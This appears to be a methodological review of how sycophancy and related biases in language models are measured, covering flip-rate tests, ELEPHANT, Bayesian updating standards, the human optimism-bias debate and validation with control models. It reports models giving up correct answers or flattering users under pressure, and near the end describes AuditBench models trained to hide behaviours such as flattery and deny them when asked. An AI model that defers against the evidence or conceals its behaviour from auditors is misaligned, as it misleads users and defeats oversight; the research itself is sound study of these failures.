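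These stories have only two possible verdicts, so disputing one implies the other. The explanation therefore can't be that a bare challenge leaves the model guessing what the user thinks, as it might in SycEval. Huang and Zhang can't say whether the models react to the stated verdict or to the confidence that comes with it.

Greater confidence from the user didn't always raise the flip rate more. Haiku 4.5's flip rate rose by 36 points when the user leaned hesitantly toward the opposite verdict but by only 11 when the user was certain. Sonnet 5's rose by 19 points with the hesitant user and 31 with the certain one. Small changes in phrasing also affected the results, mainly for challenges. An earlier wording of the mild challenge changed Sonnet 5's result by 20 points, while an earlier wording of the "fairly confident" opinion changed the results of eight of the ten models by at most one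 point.

### Undecided questions and answers of "no"

The choice of questions also affects the score. Before the replays, Huang and Zhang sampled each model's verdict on each story 21 times. The effect of contrary opinions was about 40 points larger on stories where at least four samples disagreed with the majority than on stories where all 21 agreed. For mild challenges, the difference was about 37 points.

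A model's flip rate depends on its starting position. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) defines a model's lead as how far it prefers its first answer over the one the user suggests. The model flips when the user's push is at least as large as the lead. If the push is 2 units, a model with leads of 1 and 3 on two questions will flip once, and a model with leads of 3 and 4 won't flip. The second model is no less responsive to the user, because the push is the same size for both. The paper therefore compares pushes only on questions with similar leads.

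Sonnet 5's results show how much the mix of questions could affect the score. A contrary opinion raised its flip rate by 92 points on the ten stories where it was undecided, 17.5 points on those where its samples all agreed, and 25.5 points overall. A test with equal numbers of undecided and unanimous stories would give about 55 points. Removing the undecided stories wouldn't eliminate the effect, though, because unanimous stories were common enough to contribute about half of the total effect in the three models most affected by opinions.

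The final question can also distort the result. When Huang and Zhang asked for a yes or a no, pressure shifted several models toward "no" regardless of which verdict the user expressed. The yes/no index described earlier moved reliably toward "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and user line, and toward "yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26 points.

Suppose a model first judges an action acceptable and the user disagrees. A flip is then a "no" if the final question is whether the action was acceptable, and a "yes" if it is whether the action was wrong. A 20-point shift in the index toward "no" would add about 10 points to the flip rate on the first question and subtract about 10 from the rate on the second. Asking both questions and averaging the flip rates removes most of this distortion, unless one of the rates is already close to 0% or 100%.

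The yes/no format also made the models' rankings under opinions and under challenges look much more alike. The correlation between the rankings was 0.65, but it fell to 0.34 when Huang and Zhang counted only the version in which flipping means answering "yes". Some of the apparent agreement between the rankings may therefore come from a shift toward "no" under both kinds of pressure.

### What the controls leave

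Large effects remain after all of these controls. Sonnet 5 shows a 17.5-point effect on stories where it had given the same verdict 21 times out of 21, which is hard to attribute to random variation. In one of those stories, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 judged this acceptable every time and kept its verdict in the control, but switched to "wrong" when the user was fairly confident that it was wrong.

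The effects vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 barely moved in response to contrary opinions, even on stories where it was undecided. GPT-6 Astra changed 2 of 24,000 answers in the main replays, both after the user asked if it was sure. GPT-5 mini was the most affected by opinions on the moral stories but hardly moved on the arithmetic problems. Haiku 4.5's flip rate on those problems rose by roughly 70 points. Objections clearly change some models' answers, but a single flip rate can't describe how a model responds to them in general.

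### Warmth and the user's self-image

Many requests for personal advice have no correct answer for a model to abandon. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a test for such requests that measures whether a reply protects the user's self-image too much. It includes five behaviours: comforting the user, approving of the user's conduct, using tentative language, suggesting only indirect action, and accepting the assumptions in the question.

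Scores of this kind can move in the opposite direction from flip rates. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models both ways at several stages of training. The SycEval columns show how often a model changed a right answer to a wrong one after an objection, and the ELEPHANT columns average several scores for comfort, tentative language and accepted assumptions.

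| Model | SycEval, text prediction only | SycEval, fully trained | ELEPHANT, text prediction only | ELEPHANT, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 67.9% | 52.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 45.7% | 47.5% | 74.0% |

Further training made all three models look less sycophantic on one test and more sycophantic on the other. SycEval rates were high before that training, but a model that has only learned to predict text may give inconsistent answers for many reasons. A control that replays the conversations without the objection is needed to tell how many of the changed answers were due to the user.

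Cheng and colleagues noticed a similar conflict. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model in their study, while Gemini was the most sycophantic in SycEval. However, Huang and Zhang list SycEval's version as Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the two studies tested different Gemini models.

### The human baseline

ELEPHANT compares models' replies with human replies to judge when a model protects the user's self-image too much. On 3,027 requests for advice, the eight models Cheng and colleagues tested offered emotional validation in 76% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They used tentative language in 87% of replies (people 20%), suggested only indirect action in 53% (people 17%) and accepted the user's framing in 90% (people 60%). The headline figure, that models protect users' self-image "47% more than humans", is the average of these four differences in percentage points.

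The human replies come from earlier collections of advice. People answering a stranger's question may skip the sympathy that a friend or counsellor would offer, and a different set of human advisers could give a very different baseline. Cheng and colleagues say they don't treat the human answers as correct. But a gap of 54 points shows only that models write differently from these people. Judging how much of the difference is excessive would require a standard for how much comfort is appropriate.

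To measure moral approval, ELEPHANT uses posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. According to *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025), the forum determines its verdict after 18 hours by adding up the votes for all comments supporting each verdict. Cheng and colleagues instead used the verdict of the top comment. When that comment blamed the poster, the models cleared the poster 42% of the time on average.

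Researchers disagree about how settled these verdicts are. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) treats them as a human consensus, while *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) describes posts from the same forum as typically having no single correct judgment. If 40% of readers disagreed with the top comment on a typical post, a model that judged like a randomly chosen reader would find the author not at fault 40% of the time. It would look almost as sycophantic as the average model in the study, even though it did not favour the author.

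Posts where the top comment cleared the author offer a partial check. A model that judges like a random reader should blame some of those authors, while a sycophantic model should rarely do so. Publishing the full vote split for each post would be better still, because researchers could then compare a model's approval rate with that of readers.

### The model grader

ELEPHANT uses GPT-4o to label most of the behaviours. Cheng and colleagues had three people label 750 examples, and GPT-4o agreed with the majority label at least 83% of the time on every measure. Other studies support the use of model graders. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a model's ratings of flattery and agreement matched human ratings at least as well as two people's ratings matched each other. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), three models, like human raters, could tell a chatbot designed to be sycophantic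 from one designed not to be.

A grader can label a behaviour accurately even if the behaviour isn't sycophantic. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) prints the grading prompt for validation, which tells the grader to judge only whether a response is emotionally validating, not whether the comfort was excessive or the advice was sound.

Pulipaka and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Luna write two replies to each of 50 ELEPHANT prompts. Both replies opened with the same warm sentence and contained the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion the facts supported and the other simply sided with the user. ELEPHANT's validation grader flagged 100% of the replies that followed the facts and 96% of those that sided with the user. Its framing grader did better, flagging 10% and 88% respectively.

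The framing grader's advantage largely disappeared when the style of the replies varied. Pulipaka and colleagues had the model write sound advice in five styles, including cold, direct and tentative versions. The framing grader flagged 70% to 96% of the replies in each style, compared with 96% of flattering replies that endorsed the user regardless of the facts. The grader can therefore flag a reply for working within a user's reasonable goal.

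They also generated 200 deliberately cold replies, which gave orders, challenged the user's assumptions and expressed no sympathy. These scored very well on ELEPHANT, which flagged only 2.5% for validation, 19% for framing and none for tentative language. But the *FIGS* judge found that 56.5% of them failed to respond properly to what the user had shared. That result depends on the judge, which is also a language model with its own definition of appropriate warmth, and on the single model that wrote all the replies. ELEPHANT's validation score is flawed whichever judge is used, because it counts any comfort as sycophancy and so rewards a model for removing it.

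### Two sides of the same conflict

ELEPHANT's moral test uses neither the human baseline nor the model grader. A later version includes 1,591 pairs of posts, with each pair describing the same conflict from opposite sides. The model can reply only that a post's author is or isn't at fault, and it counts as sycophantic if it finds neither author at fault. Researchers can compare the two verdicts directly, as *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) did with 1,000 of these pairs.

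This test still has OptimismBench's problem, since a general tendency can lead a model to give the same reply twice. A lenient model might clear nearly everyone, whoever tells the story. In some conflicts nobody is seriously at fault, so clearing both people is the right answer.

*SyPS* (2026) comes closer to a matched control because it uses eight versions of each request, all describing the same situation. Some versions add a line expressing confidence, distress or a wish for approval. Any consistent change in the replies must come from that line, but replying more warmly to a distressed user may be appropriate.

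Combining the two designs would separate leniency from sycophancy. A researcher could add a third version of each conflict, told by someone who wasn't involved, and ask for a verdict on each person. A lenient model would clear both people in this version too, while a sycophantic model would be more likely to clear a person when that person was asking.

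## Changing an answer for good reasons and bad ones

After researchers remove chance and wording effects from a flip rate, some of the remaining changes may still be reasonable, because users are often right. To call a change sycophantic, a researcher needs a standard for how much an answer should change when a user disagrees with it.

### How far an answer should move

Bayes' theorem provides that standard. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a model is 70% sure of A, and a user says B. If users are right 80% of the time, a user will say B in 20% of the cases where A is correct and 80% of the cases where B is. The odds of A against B change from 70:30 to

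(70 × 0.2) : (30 × 0.8) = 14 : 24,

so the probability of A falls to about 37% and the model should switch. If users are right only 60% of the time, the odds become 28:18. The probability of A is then about 61%, and the model should keep its answer but be less sure of it. With two options, the model should switch whenever users are right more often than its own confidence in A.

A high flip rate can therefore be correct. If a calibrated model is 70% sure of half its answers and 95% sure of the rest, and users who are right 80% of the time dispute all of them, it should change the half it is less sure of, a flip rate of 50%, and changing none would be too stubborn.

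A user's answer can be stronger evidence when the question has more options. Suppose the model gives A 70%, B 20%, and C and D 5% each, and a user who is right 60% of the time says B. If users' mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, A falls to 41% and B rises to 53%, so the model should switch. But if B is a tempting mistake that users make 30% of the time when another option is correct, A falls only to 58%, so the model should keep A.

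Even "are you sure?" can be evidence that an answer is wrong. If users question 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a model that was 70% sure of its answer should drop to 44% when questioned. If they question right and wrong answers equally often, it should stay at 70%. A researcher who challenges every answer creates the second situation, but the model may have no way to know that. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) therefore judges a change by the support available when the model makes it, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct.

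### Good news and bad news

Psychologists studying optimism have argued for a decade over how to apply this standard to people. In *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011) asked 19 people to estimate their chances of each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they showed the participant the average chance for someone in similar circumstances. They asked for all the estimates again in a second session. In their illustration, one person puts the risk of cancer at 40%, sees an average of 30% and lowers the estimate to 31%. Another starts at 10%, sees the same average and raises the estimate only to 14%.

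Fifteen of the 19 participants changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. For each extra point between their first estimate and the average, participants shifted their estimates by about 0.72 points after good news and 0.33 after bad news. They remembered both kinds of news equally well. Sharot and colleagues concluded that people stay optimistic because they learn less from information that should worry them.

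Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that the pattern is a statistical artifact. A participant's own risk can differ from the average person's, so a sensible participant shouldn't simply adopt the average. The participant's first estimate combines a belief about the average with what they know about themselves, and the new figure corrects only the belief about the average.

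*Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) defends the original finding but gives a clear example of this problem. A man thinks the average risk of being robbed is 40% and his own is 10%. He then learns that the average is 30%. This is good news, and by Bayes' theorem his own estimate should fall to about 7%. But the test classes it as bad news because 30% is higher than his own 10%, so his correct change counts as a move in the wrong direction.

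Unbiased people can revise their estimates by different amounts even when the test labels the news correctly. In the table, three invented people overestimate or underestimate the average by 20 points, then learn that it is 30%. They all follow Bayes' theorem but have different information about themselves.

| What they know about themselves | Good news (thought the average was 50%) | Bad news (thought the average was 10%) |
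|---|---|---|
| Halves their odds | 33% → 18%, a move of 16 points | 5% → 18%, a move of 12 points |
| Makes no difference | 50% → 30%, a move of 20 points | 10% → 30%, a move of 20 points |
| Doubles their odds | 67% → 46%, a move of 21 points | 18% → 46%, a move of 28 points |

People who have reason to think they are safer than average look optimistic, and those who have reason to think the opposite look pessimistic. According to Garrett and Sharot, Shah and colleagues simulated 52 people for an event with a 30% average risk, and 93% of them were safer than average. The simulated people seemed to learn more from good news than from bad. Shah and colleagues also ran five experiments, found no evidence of optimistic updating, and concluded that no robust test of it yet existed.

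### Garrett and Sharot's reply

Garrett and Sharot objected that real participants don't resemble the simulated ones. Using data from an earlier study, they calculated the factor by which each participant's personal information multiplied the odds. The factor averaged 1.12, which they could not distinguish from 1, and another research group had found 1.55. With values above 1, the artifact should make people look pessimistic.

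But an average of ratios is a poor summary, because halving the odds and doubling them are opposite effects of equal size, yet ½ and 2 average 1.25 instead of 1. Garrett and Sharot acknowledge that the average ratio can exceed 1 even when people rate themselves as safer than others overall, and that this happened in their data.

It is better to calculate the Bayesian change for each event and compare it with the actual change. When Garrett and Sharot did this for 32 participants, the gap between the two was larger after bad news than after good news. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating* reports the same result for 27 people. Their estimates changed by 1.08 points more after good news than after bad news, although the Bayesian calculation gave a change 0.93 points larger after bad news.

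Participants in that study also revised their beliefs too little in both directions, by 3.5 points after good news and 5.5 after bad. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* likewise finds that people generally revise their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires. Some of the apparent resistance to bad news is therefore a general tendency to revise too little.

Garrett and Sharot identified a second artifact. Suppose an event has an average risk of 20% and people's first estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Estimates above 20% are too high by 40 points on average, and those below it are too low by 10. If everyone moves halfway to 20%, the first group moves 20 points on average and the second moves 5. When the event is a misfortune, the group that moves more has received good news, so people look optimistic. When the event is welcome, the same group has received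 bad news, and people look pessimistic.

In 1,000 simulated experiments, random answerers saw the mostly low averages from two of Shah and colleagues' experiments. Every simulation showed false optimism about bad events and false pessimism about good ones. When the averages centred on 50%, a false difference appeared in only about 5% of simulations, as expected by chance.

Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, compared the gaps between first estimates and the averages shown in experiments by Shah and colleagues. For good events, the gap was 13.6 points when the news was bad and 7.3 when it was good. For bad events, it was 12.1 points when the news was good and 8.3 when it was bad. The difference in gaps for good events could explain why Shah and colleagues had found pessimistic updating for those events.

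The same artifact would make people look optimistic about rare misfortunes, which researchers had usually studied. Sharot and colleagues had checked for unequal gaps and found a difference that fell just short of statistical significance with 19 participants (p ≈ 0.08). Their figures of 0.72 and 0.33 are less vulnerable because they measure movement relative to the gap.

To avoid the problem, Garrett and Sharot ran a new study using 54 everyday events that could happen in the coming month, such as an argument with a relative. They surveyed 227 other people to get the averages and chose events whose averages centred on 50%. The 142 participants changed their estimates for bad events by 10.7 points after good news and 6.6 after bad news. For good events, they changed them by 8.7 points after good news and 7.8 after bad news.

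Unequal gaps do not easily explain the result for bad events, and the analysis also controlled for them. But the result applies to people with few symptoms of depression, since Garrett and Sharot excluded 56 of the 200 recruits for possible depression. The difference for good events was under one point. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* describes the evidence on good events as mixed, with one study finding pessimism, another optimism and a third no bias.

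### Events that are neither good nor bad

In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tried a different control, using events that people consider neutral. If people still revise their estimates more in one direction, a desire for good news can't be the reason. Burton and colleagues found such an asymmetry in three preregistered studies with 300 participants in total, although it varied between samples and methods of analysis.

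Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed these data together with a fourth experiment. They state that the Bayesian, learning-rate and regression analyses all failed to show the effect, but in their table one of the two Bayesian measures shows an asymmetry in three of the four experiments and in the combined data (p = 0.001). The other combined results have p-values of 0.06 and 0.07, just above the usual significance threshold.

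They also ran a new experiment in which 100 people judged events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. The averages ranged from 10% to 70% on a response scale from 3% to 77%. Participants moved about equally in both directions. This suggests a balanced version of the test doesn't necessarily create an asymmetry, but it doesn't show that earlier versions were free of one.

The most convincing experiment would include good, bad and neutral events with equally balanced averages. Garrett and Sharot's 2017 study came close, but its analysis left out the events that participants rated as neutral, about seven of the 54. The evidence that people learn less from bad news is therefore better than the original critique allowed, but an asymmetry is not evidence of optimism until researchers have checked what unbiased people would do on the same questions.

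### Agreement and criticism in language models

Researchers could give language models the same test, and both artifacts would carry over because neither depends on motives. A model that learns the average success rate of similar projects should combine it with what it knows about this one. If most of the averages are low, downward corrections will also tend to be larger than upward ones.

According to Shapira and colleagues, earlier research has often found that models depart from Bayesian benchmarks. In one of the studies they cite, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) link models' changes of mind to overconfidence in their initial choices and underconfidence when criticized.

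An unbiased model can lose more confidence after criticism than it gains after agreement, so this difference alone doesn't show that a model is underconfident under criticism. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of two answers and hears from an adviser who is right 80% of the time. If the adviser agrees, the model's confidence should rise to 97%, a change of 7 points. If the adviser disagrees, it should fall to 69%, a change of 21 points. The fall is about three times as large because confidence that starts at 90% has less room to rise.

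Measuring the change in log odds, the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), removes this difference. In the example, agreement raises the log odds by 1.39 and criticism lowers them by the same amount. If criticism still changed the log odds more than agreement did, that would be evidence that the model gives criticism more weight, provided the advice is equally reliable in both cases.

### Checking a model against its own probabilities

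Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to apply the Bayesian standard to questions with no agreed answer. They use the model's own probabilities. For an outcome such as a negotiation ending in a deal, they ask a model for four numbers:

- the chance of the outcome before some new evidence (the prior)
- the chance of seeing the evidence if the outcome will happen
- the chance of seeing it if the outcome won't happen
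- the chance of the outcome given the evidence (the posterior).

Suppose a model gives a deal a 40% chance. It considers a price cut 60% likely if there will be a deal and 20% likely if there won't. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a deal after a price cut should be

(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 67%.

If the model's stated posterior is 75%, it has moved 8 points too far by its own standards.

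Atwell and colleagues asked models for the posterior in three ways: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named person who believes the outcome will happen, and with "I believe" in place of the person's name. The named person serves as a control, because anyone's opinion might be evidence. The questions covered conversations, moral judgments and cultural norms. The table shows the shifts in log odds for six models. The last column shows how far the extra shift for a user would move an estimate of 50%.

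| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Extra shift when the opinion is the user's | A 50% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 | 59% |
| Phi-4 14B | +0.18 | +0.20 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.32 | +0.08 | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 | 52% |

All six extra shifts are statistically significant, but they are small for the two commercial models. Most of GPT-4o-mini's response to a user's opinion would also have occurred if the opinion had been someone else's. The prompts give no obvious reason to trust the user more than the named person, so the extra shift is reasonable evidence of sycophancy.

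*BASIL*'s second measure is less convincing. It compares the stated posterior with the Bayesian one and checks whether a user's opinion increases the error. But the Bayesian posterior is based only on the original evidence. If the user is usually right, their opinion should change the posterior, and the measure would count that change as error.

Atwell and colleagues report that a user's opinion increases error when a model has already moved its estimate too far and usually reduces error when the model hasn't moved it far enough. They calculated this for cases in which the opinion pushed the estimate upward. If an estimate is already too high, pushing it higher must increase the error, so the first half of the finding is true by construction. When the two groups are combined, the change in error ranges from −0.03 to +0.06 across the six models, with no consistent direction.

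### Four self-reports instead of one

The prior, the two likelihoods and the posterior in *BASIL* are all self-reports, so each can contain the errors that affect any stated probability. In the negotiation example, suppose a yes-bias raises the two likelihoods from 60% and 20% to 70% and 30%. The calculated posterior falls from 67% to 61%, and a model that stated the correct 67% would seem to have moved 6 points too far.

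Rounding can matter even more. If the model had put the chance of a price cut without a deal at 1%, the posterior would be 98%. Rounding that 1% up to 5% would lower the posterior to 89%.

The results depend on how Atwell and colleagues asked the question. When the prompt contained no opinion, Phi-4's typical error was 0.26 if it gave a percentage and 0.51 if it said how many times out of ten it would call a statement true. Llama 3.2 1B's extra shift toward the user was 1.16 when they asked for a percentage once without randomness, and 0.35 when they asked five times with some randomness.

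Atwell and colleagues say they measure observable commitments, not hidden beliefs. This is sensible, because contradictory probabilities can mislead a user whatever produces them. But consistency alone is a weak standard, because a model that answered 50% to every question would be useless and still have no Bayesian error or sycophantic shift.

Researchers could avoid some of these problems by using evidence of known strength. For example, they could tell the model that a source has been right on 80% of similar questions. They would still need to know the model's confidence before it was given the source's answer, but they could estimate that from its accuracy on many questions.

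### Users, experts and other sources

Shapira and colleagues compared users to a wider range of sources. They tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) on multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a sentence to each question, attributing a wrong answer to the user, someone the user had asked, an expert, a reference work, several independent sources or a lookup tool. The wrong answer was the incorrect option that another model found most plausible.

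All of these sources led models to adopt wrong answers, and credible sources had much more influence than users. Models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a higher accuracy rate (20%, 50% or 90%). When a user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's. Responding to apparent evidence explains these results, while a general tendency to agree with the user doesn't.

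Another experiment tested whether models defer because the user will see the answer. In one condition, the prompt stated that the user would see the answer and could respond. In the other, only a private grader would see it. The user's false belief shifted answers by a similar amount in both conditions.

The models might have ignored the information about who would see the answer, so Shapira and colleagues checked that they understood the conditions and could act on them. They asked the models comprehension questions and gave them a separate task of choosing between options. For example, one option earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while another always earned 0.4.

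This is good evidence that models don't adjust their deference to the audience in this setting. Approval could still be the original cause, because training that rewards agreement could leave a habit of deferring that persists when no user is present. The prompts in both conditions also stated that only factual correctness would affect the score, which may have reduced any effect of the audience.

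Models still followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Part of this difference could be reasonable, because a user who reports that a friend chose B hasn't endorsed B. *BASIL* avoids this problem by stating directly what the third party believes, and it also found that models gave the user's view extra weight. The two studies suggest that models do favour users' opinions, but that a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates how much.

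### Models that rarely change their answers

A model can avoid deferring to users by rarely changing its answers. Shapira and colleagues tested this on questions the model had already answered, half of them correctly and half incorrectly. They suggested a wrong answer when the model had been right and the correct answer when it had been wrong.

| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
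|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A test with suggestions only from users would favour Opus 5. But Opus 5 also rejected most suggestions from credible sources, including correct ones. Sonnet 5 distinguished more between the two kinds of source, with a gap of 20 points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

Neither model's overall rate shows whether it changed the answers it should have. A model that adopted every suggestion would finish with half of its answers correct, and so would one that adopted none. A perfect model would adopt only the correct half of the suggestions. Separate rates for correct and incorrect suggestions would show how close each model comes to doing so.

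Differences in confidence could also explain the contrast between the models. If Opus 5 was much surer of its first answers, it should have changed fewer of them. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, so they also compared each model with itself after adding instructions against sycophancy. Where the instructions reduced deference to users, they tended to reduce the use of credible sources too. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the four leading models.

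### The cost of suppressing sycophancy

To find out why these behaviours change together, Shapira and colleagues altered two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They identified 1,000 weights (numbers a model learns in training), out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers and set them to zero. The models became less sycophantic and their general performance hardly changed, but they also corrected fewer mistakes when a reliable source gave them the right answer.

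Deferring to users and deferring to reliable sources depend on only some of the same weights. Shapira and colleagues first selected 1,000 weights using examples with users. When they used reliable sources instead, about a third of the selected weights were the same. When they repeated the original selection with new examples, 70% to 85% were the same. It may therefore be possible to reduce one behaviour without harming the other, although they didn't find a way to do it.

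Ma, Zou and colleagues (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026) measured the downside of training models against sycophancy. They tested four open models on facts, common misconceptions, claim checking and mathematics. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If its first answer was wrong, the next message contained a reference note supporting the right answer. In another version, the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, beginning with "I think".

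| Model | Gives up a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it after the same note as the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

All four models corrected fewer answers when the note appeared as the user's opinion than when it appeared as a reference note. This is the opposite of favouring the user, and it may be sensible, since a reference note usually deserves more trust than an opinion. The models could still give too much weight to a user's bare assertion, even if they give more to a document.

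Ma and colleagues then trained each model to keep right answers under pressure. On the claim-checking questions, this reduced Llama 3.1 8B's rate of giving up right answers by 33 points. But it also reduced the rate of justified corrections by 54 points with the reference note and 49 with the user's version. Training the model to accept evidence raised its rate of justified corrections in mathematics by 15 points, but also raised its rate of giving up right answers by 12.

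Training against pressure succeeded in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, and Ma and colleagues count a loss of justified updating in nine of those 12. Some of these losses were small. For Llama 3.2 3B on factual questions, corrections rose by 5 points with the reference note and fell by only 1.2 points with the user's version. Training on both goals at once reduced the conflict between them for some models but didn't eliminate it.

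Training a model to resist pressure doesn't have to make it less likely to correct itself for good reasons, though. On the same factual questions, training Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure reduced how often it gave in by 42 points, while justified corrections rose by about 10 points with either version of the note.

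## Building a test that can tell bias from artifact

A single control, such as a corrected answer key or a replay without the user's objection, removes one artifact. To claim that a model is biased, a researcher has to combine several controls and check that the resulting test still detects the bias when it is present. The full procedure has seven steps:

1. State the bias and the result that would count against it.
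2. Run a simulated unbiased respondent through the whole scoring pipeline.
3. Run a model that deliberately has the bias.
4. Vary the suspected feature and the wording independently.
5. Add a matched control.
6. Score the answers against known outcomes.
7. Repeat the test with a second instrument.

### What would count against the claim

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks defined the ability or tendency they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% came with any evidence that they measured what their designers intended, even counting a designer's suggestion that the tasks captured what users want. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

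A test needs a more specific claim than "The model is overconfident about its coding," such as "The model overestimates its own chance of success by more than it overestimates the chance of another model that succeeds equally often." A difference of zero or less between the two overestimates would count against this claim. Tests are most informative when bias and artifact predict opposite results, as they did for the rare good events that Harris and colleagues studied.

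A model can be biased even if a test finds no statistically significant difference. If the estimate is 1 point and the confidence interval runs from −4 to +6, the bias could still be large. Gupta and colleagues, in their audit of SycEval, therefore supported each claim of no effect with a Bayes factor or an equivalence test. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a limit chosen in advance.

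Researchers should also choose the statistical model in advance. When Chae and colleagues let the size of self-preference differ between judges, their estimates stayed the same, but the average was no longer significant for any rated quality. The judges differed so much that ten were too few to establish a general tendency.

### A respondent without the bias

Harris and colleagues applied the comparison method to simulated unbiased people, including a million random samples of 25 to 400 people. From the results, they learned how much false optimism to expect at each level of risk.

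Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, did something similar for measures of confidence. They simulated ten answers to each of 100,000 questions, with difficulty spread evenly from certain success to certain failure, and scored four simple respondents. The last column of the table shows the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half.

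| Simulated respondent | ECE | Brier score | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows whether each answer is right | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Knows only how hard each question is | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| States 100% or 0% at random, with odds set by the difficulty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Always states 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The second respondent ignores the answer, so it gives equal confidence to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. It still does well on all three measures, so good scores on them aren't evidence that a model can check its own answers. Xia and colleagues added a measure of how much confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes, and the second respondent scores zero on it. They also tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 real models. Most gave stable results when the wording changed but had trouble distinguishing answers with different meanings.

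A simulation should include every step between the raw reply and the published score, such as rounding, grading and discarded replies. Cho and Koshiyama, for example, discarded answers of exactly 50% and found that keeping them changed Skew by at most 1.3 points. A simulation could have estimated this effect before they collected any data.

Researchers can also build an unbiased respondent by shuffling real answers. When Moran and Whiting did this with yes-or-no judgments, they treated a pattern shared between models as real only if it was stronger than in about 95 of 100 shuffles.

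An unbiased respondent can usually be simulated in more than one way. The dispute over good and bad news was partly about whether the simulated people resembled the real participants. It is safer to simulate several respondents, with different amounts of noise and yes-bias, and report the range of their scores. A simulation also can't reveal an artifact that its designer left out. If the real answer key contains mistakes and the simulated one doesn't, the simulated respondent will score better than it would on the real test.

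### A model with the bias built in

A test that gives every model a score of zero would pass the check with an unbiased respondent, so researchers also need a positive control, a case where they know the bias is present. Cho and Koshiyama call their 15 questions with stated base rates a positive control, but the correct score on those questions is zero, which makes them a negative control. They could have instructed a model to raise its estimates of good outcomes by 20 points and lower its estimates of bad ones by 20. The model's Skew would not have changed, which would have exposed the flaw in OptimismBench.

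Instructions are the easiest way to create a biased model. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used them in *Bloom* to check an automated testing tool from Anthropic. (This is not the Gupta who wrote the SycEval audit.) They instructed Claude models to show one of ten odd traits and hid those instructions from the model that graded the conversations. The tool separated nine of the ten altered models from their ordinary versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often, so a positive control also needs a comparison model without the trait. Detection also depended on which model played the user. One trait raised the score by only about 1 point with GPT-5 in that role, compared with about 6 points with other models.

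Training can produce a more lasting bias. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, deference to users and self-promotion. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. In automated tests with 50 scenarios per model, every model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama 3.3 70B did. These models would be a demanding check for questionnaires, because self-reports could miss a bias that a behavioural test finds.

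Researchers still have to confirm that the bias is there. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used only the seven smaller AuditBench models that passed a preregistered check of how clearly they showed their trained behaviour. One of the seven had "contextual optimism", so it could help validate a test of that kind of optimism.

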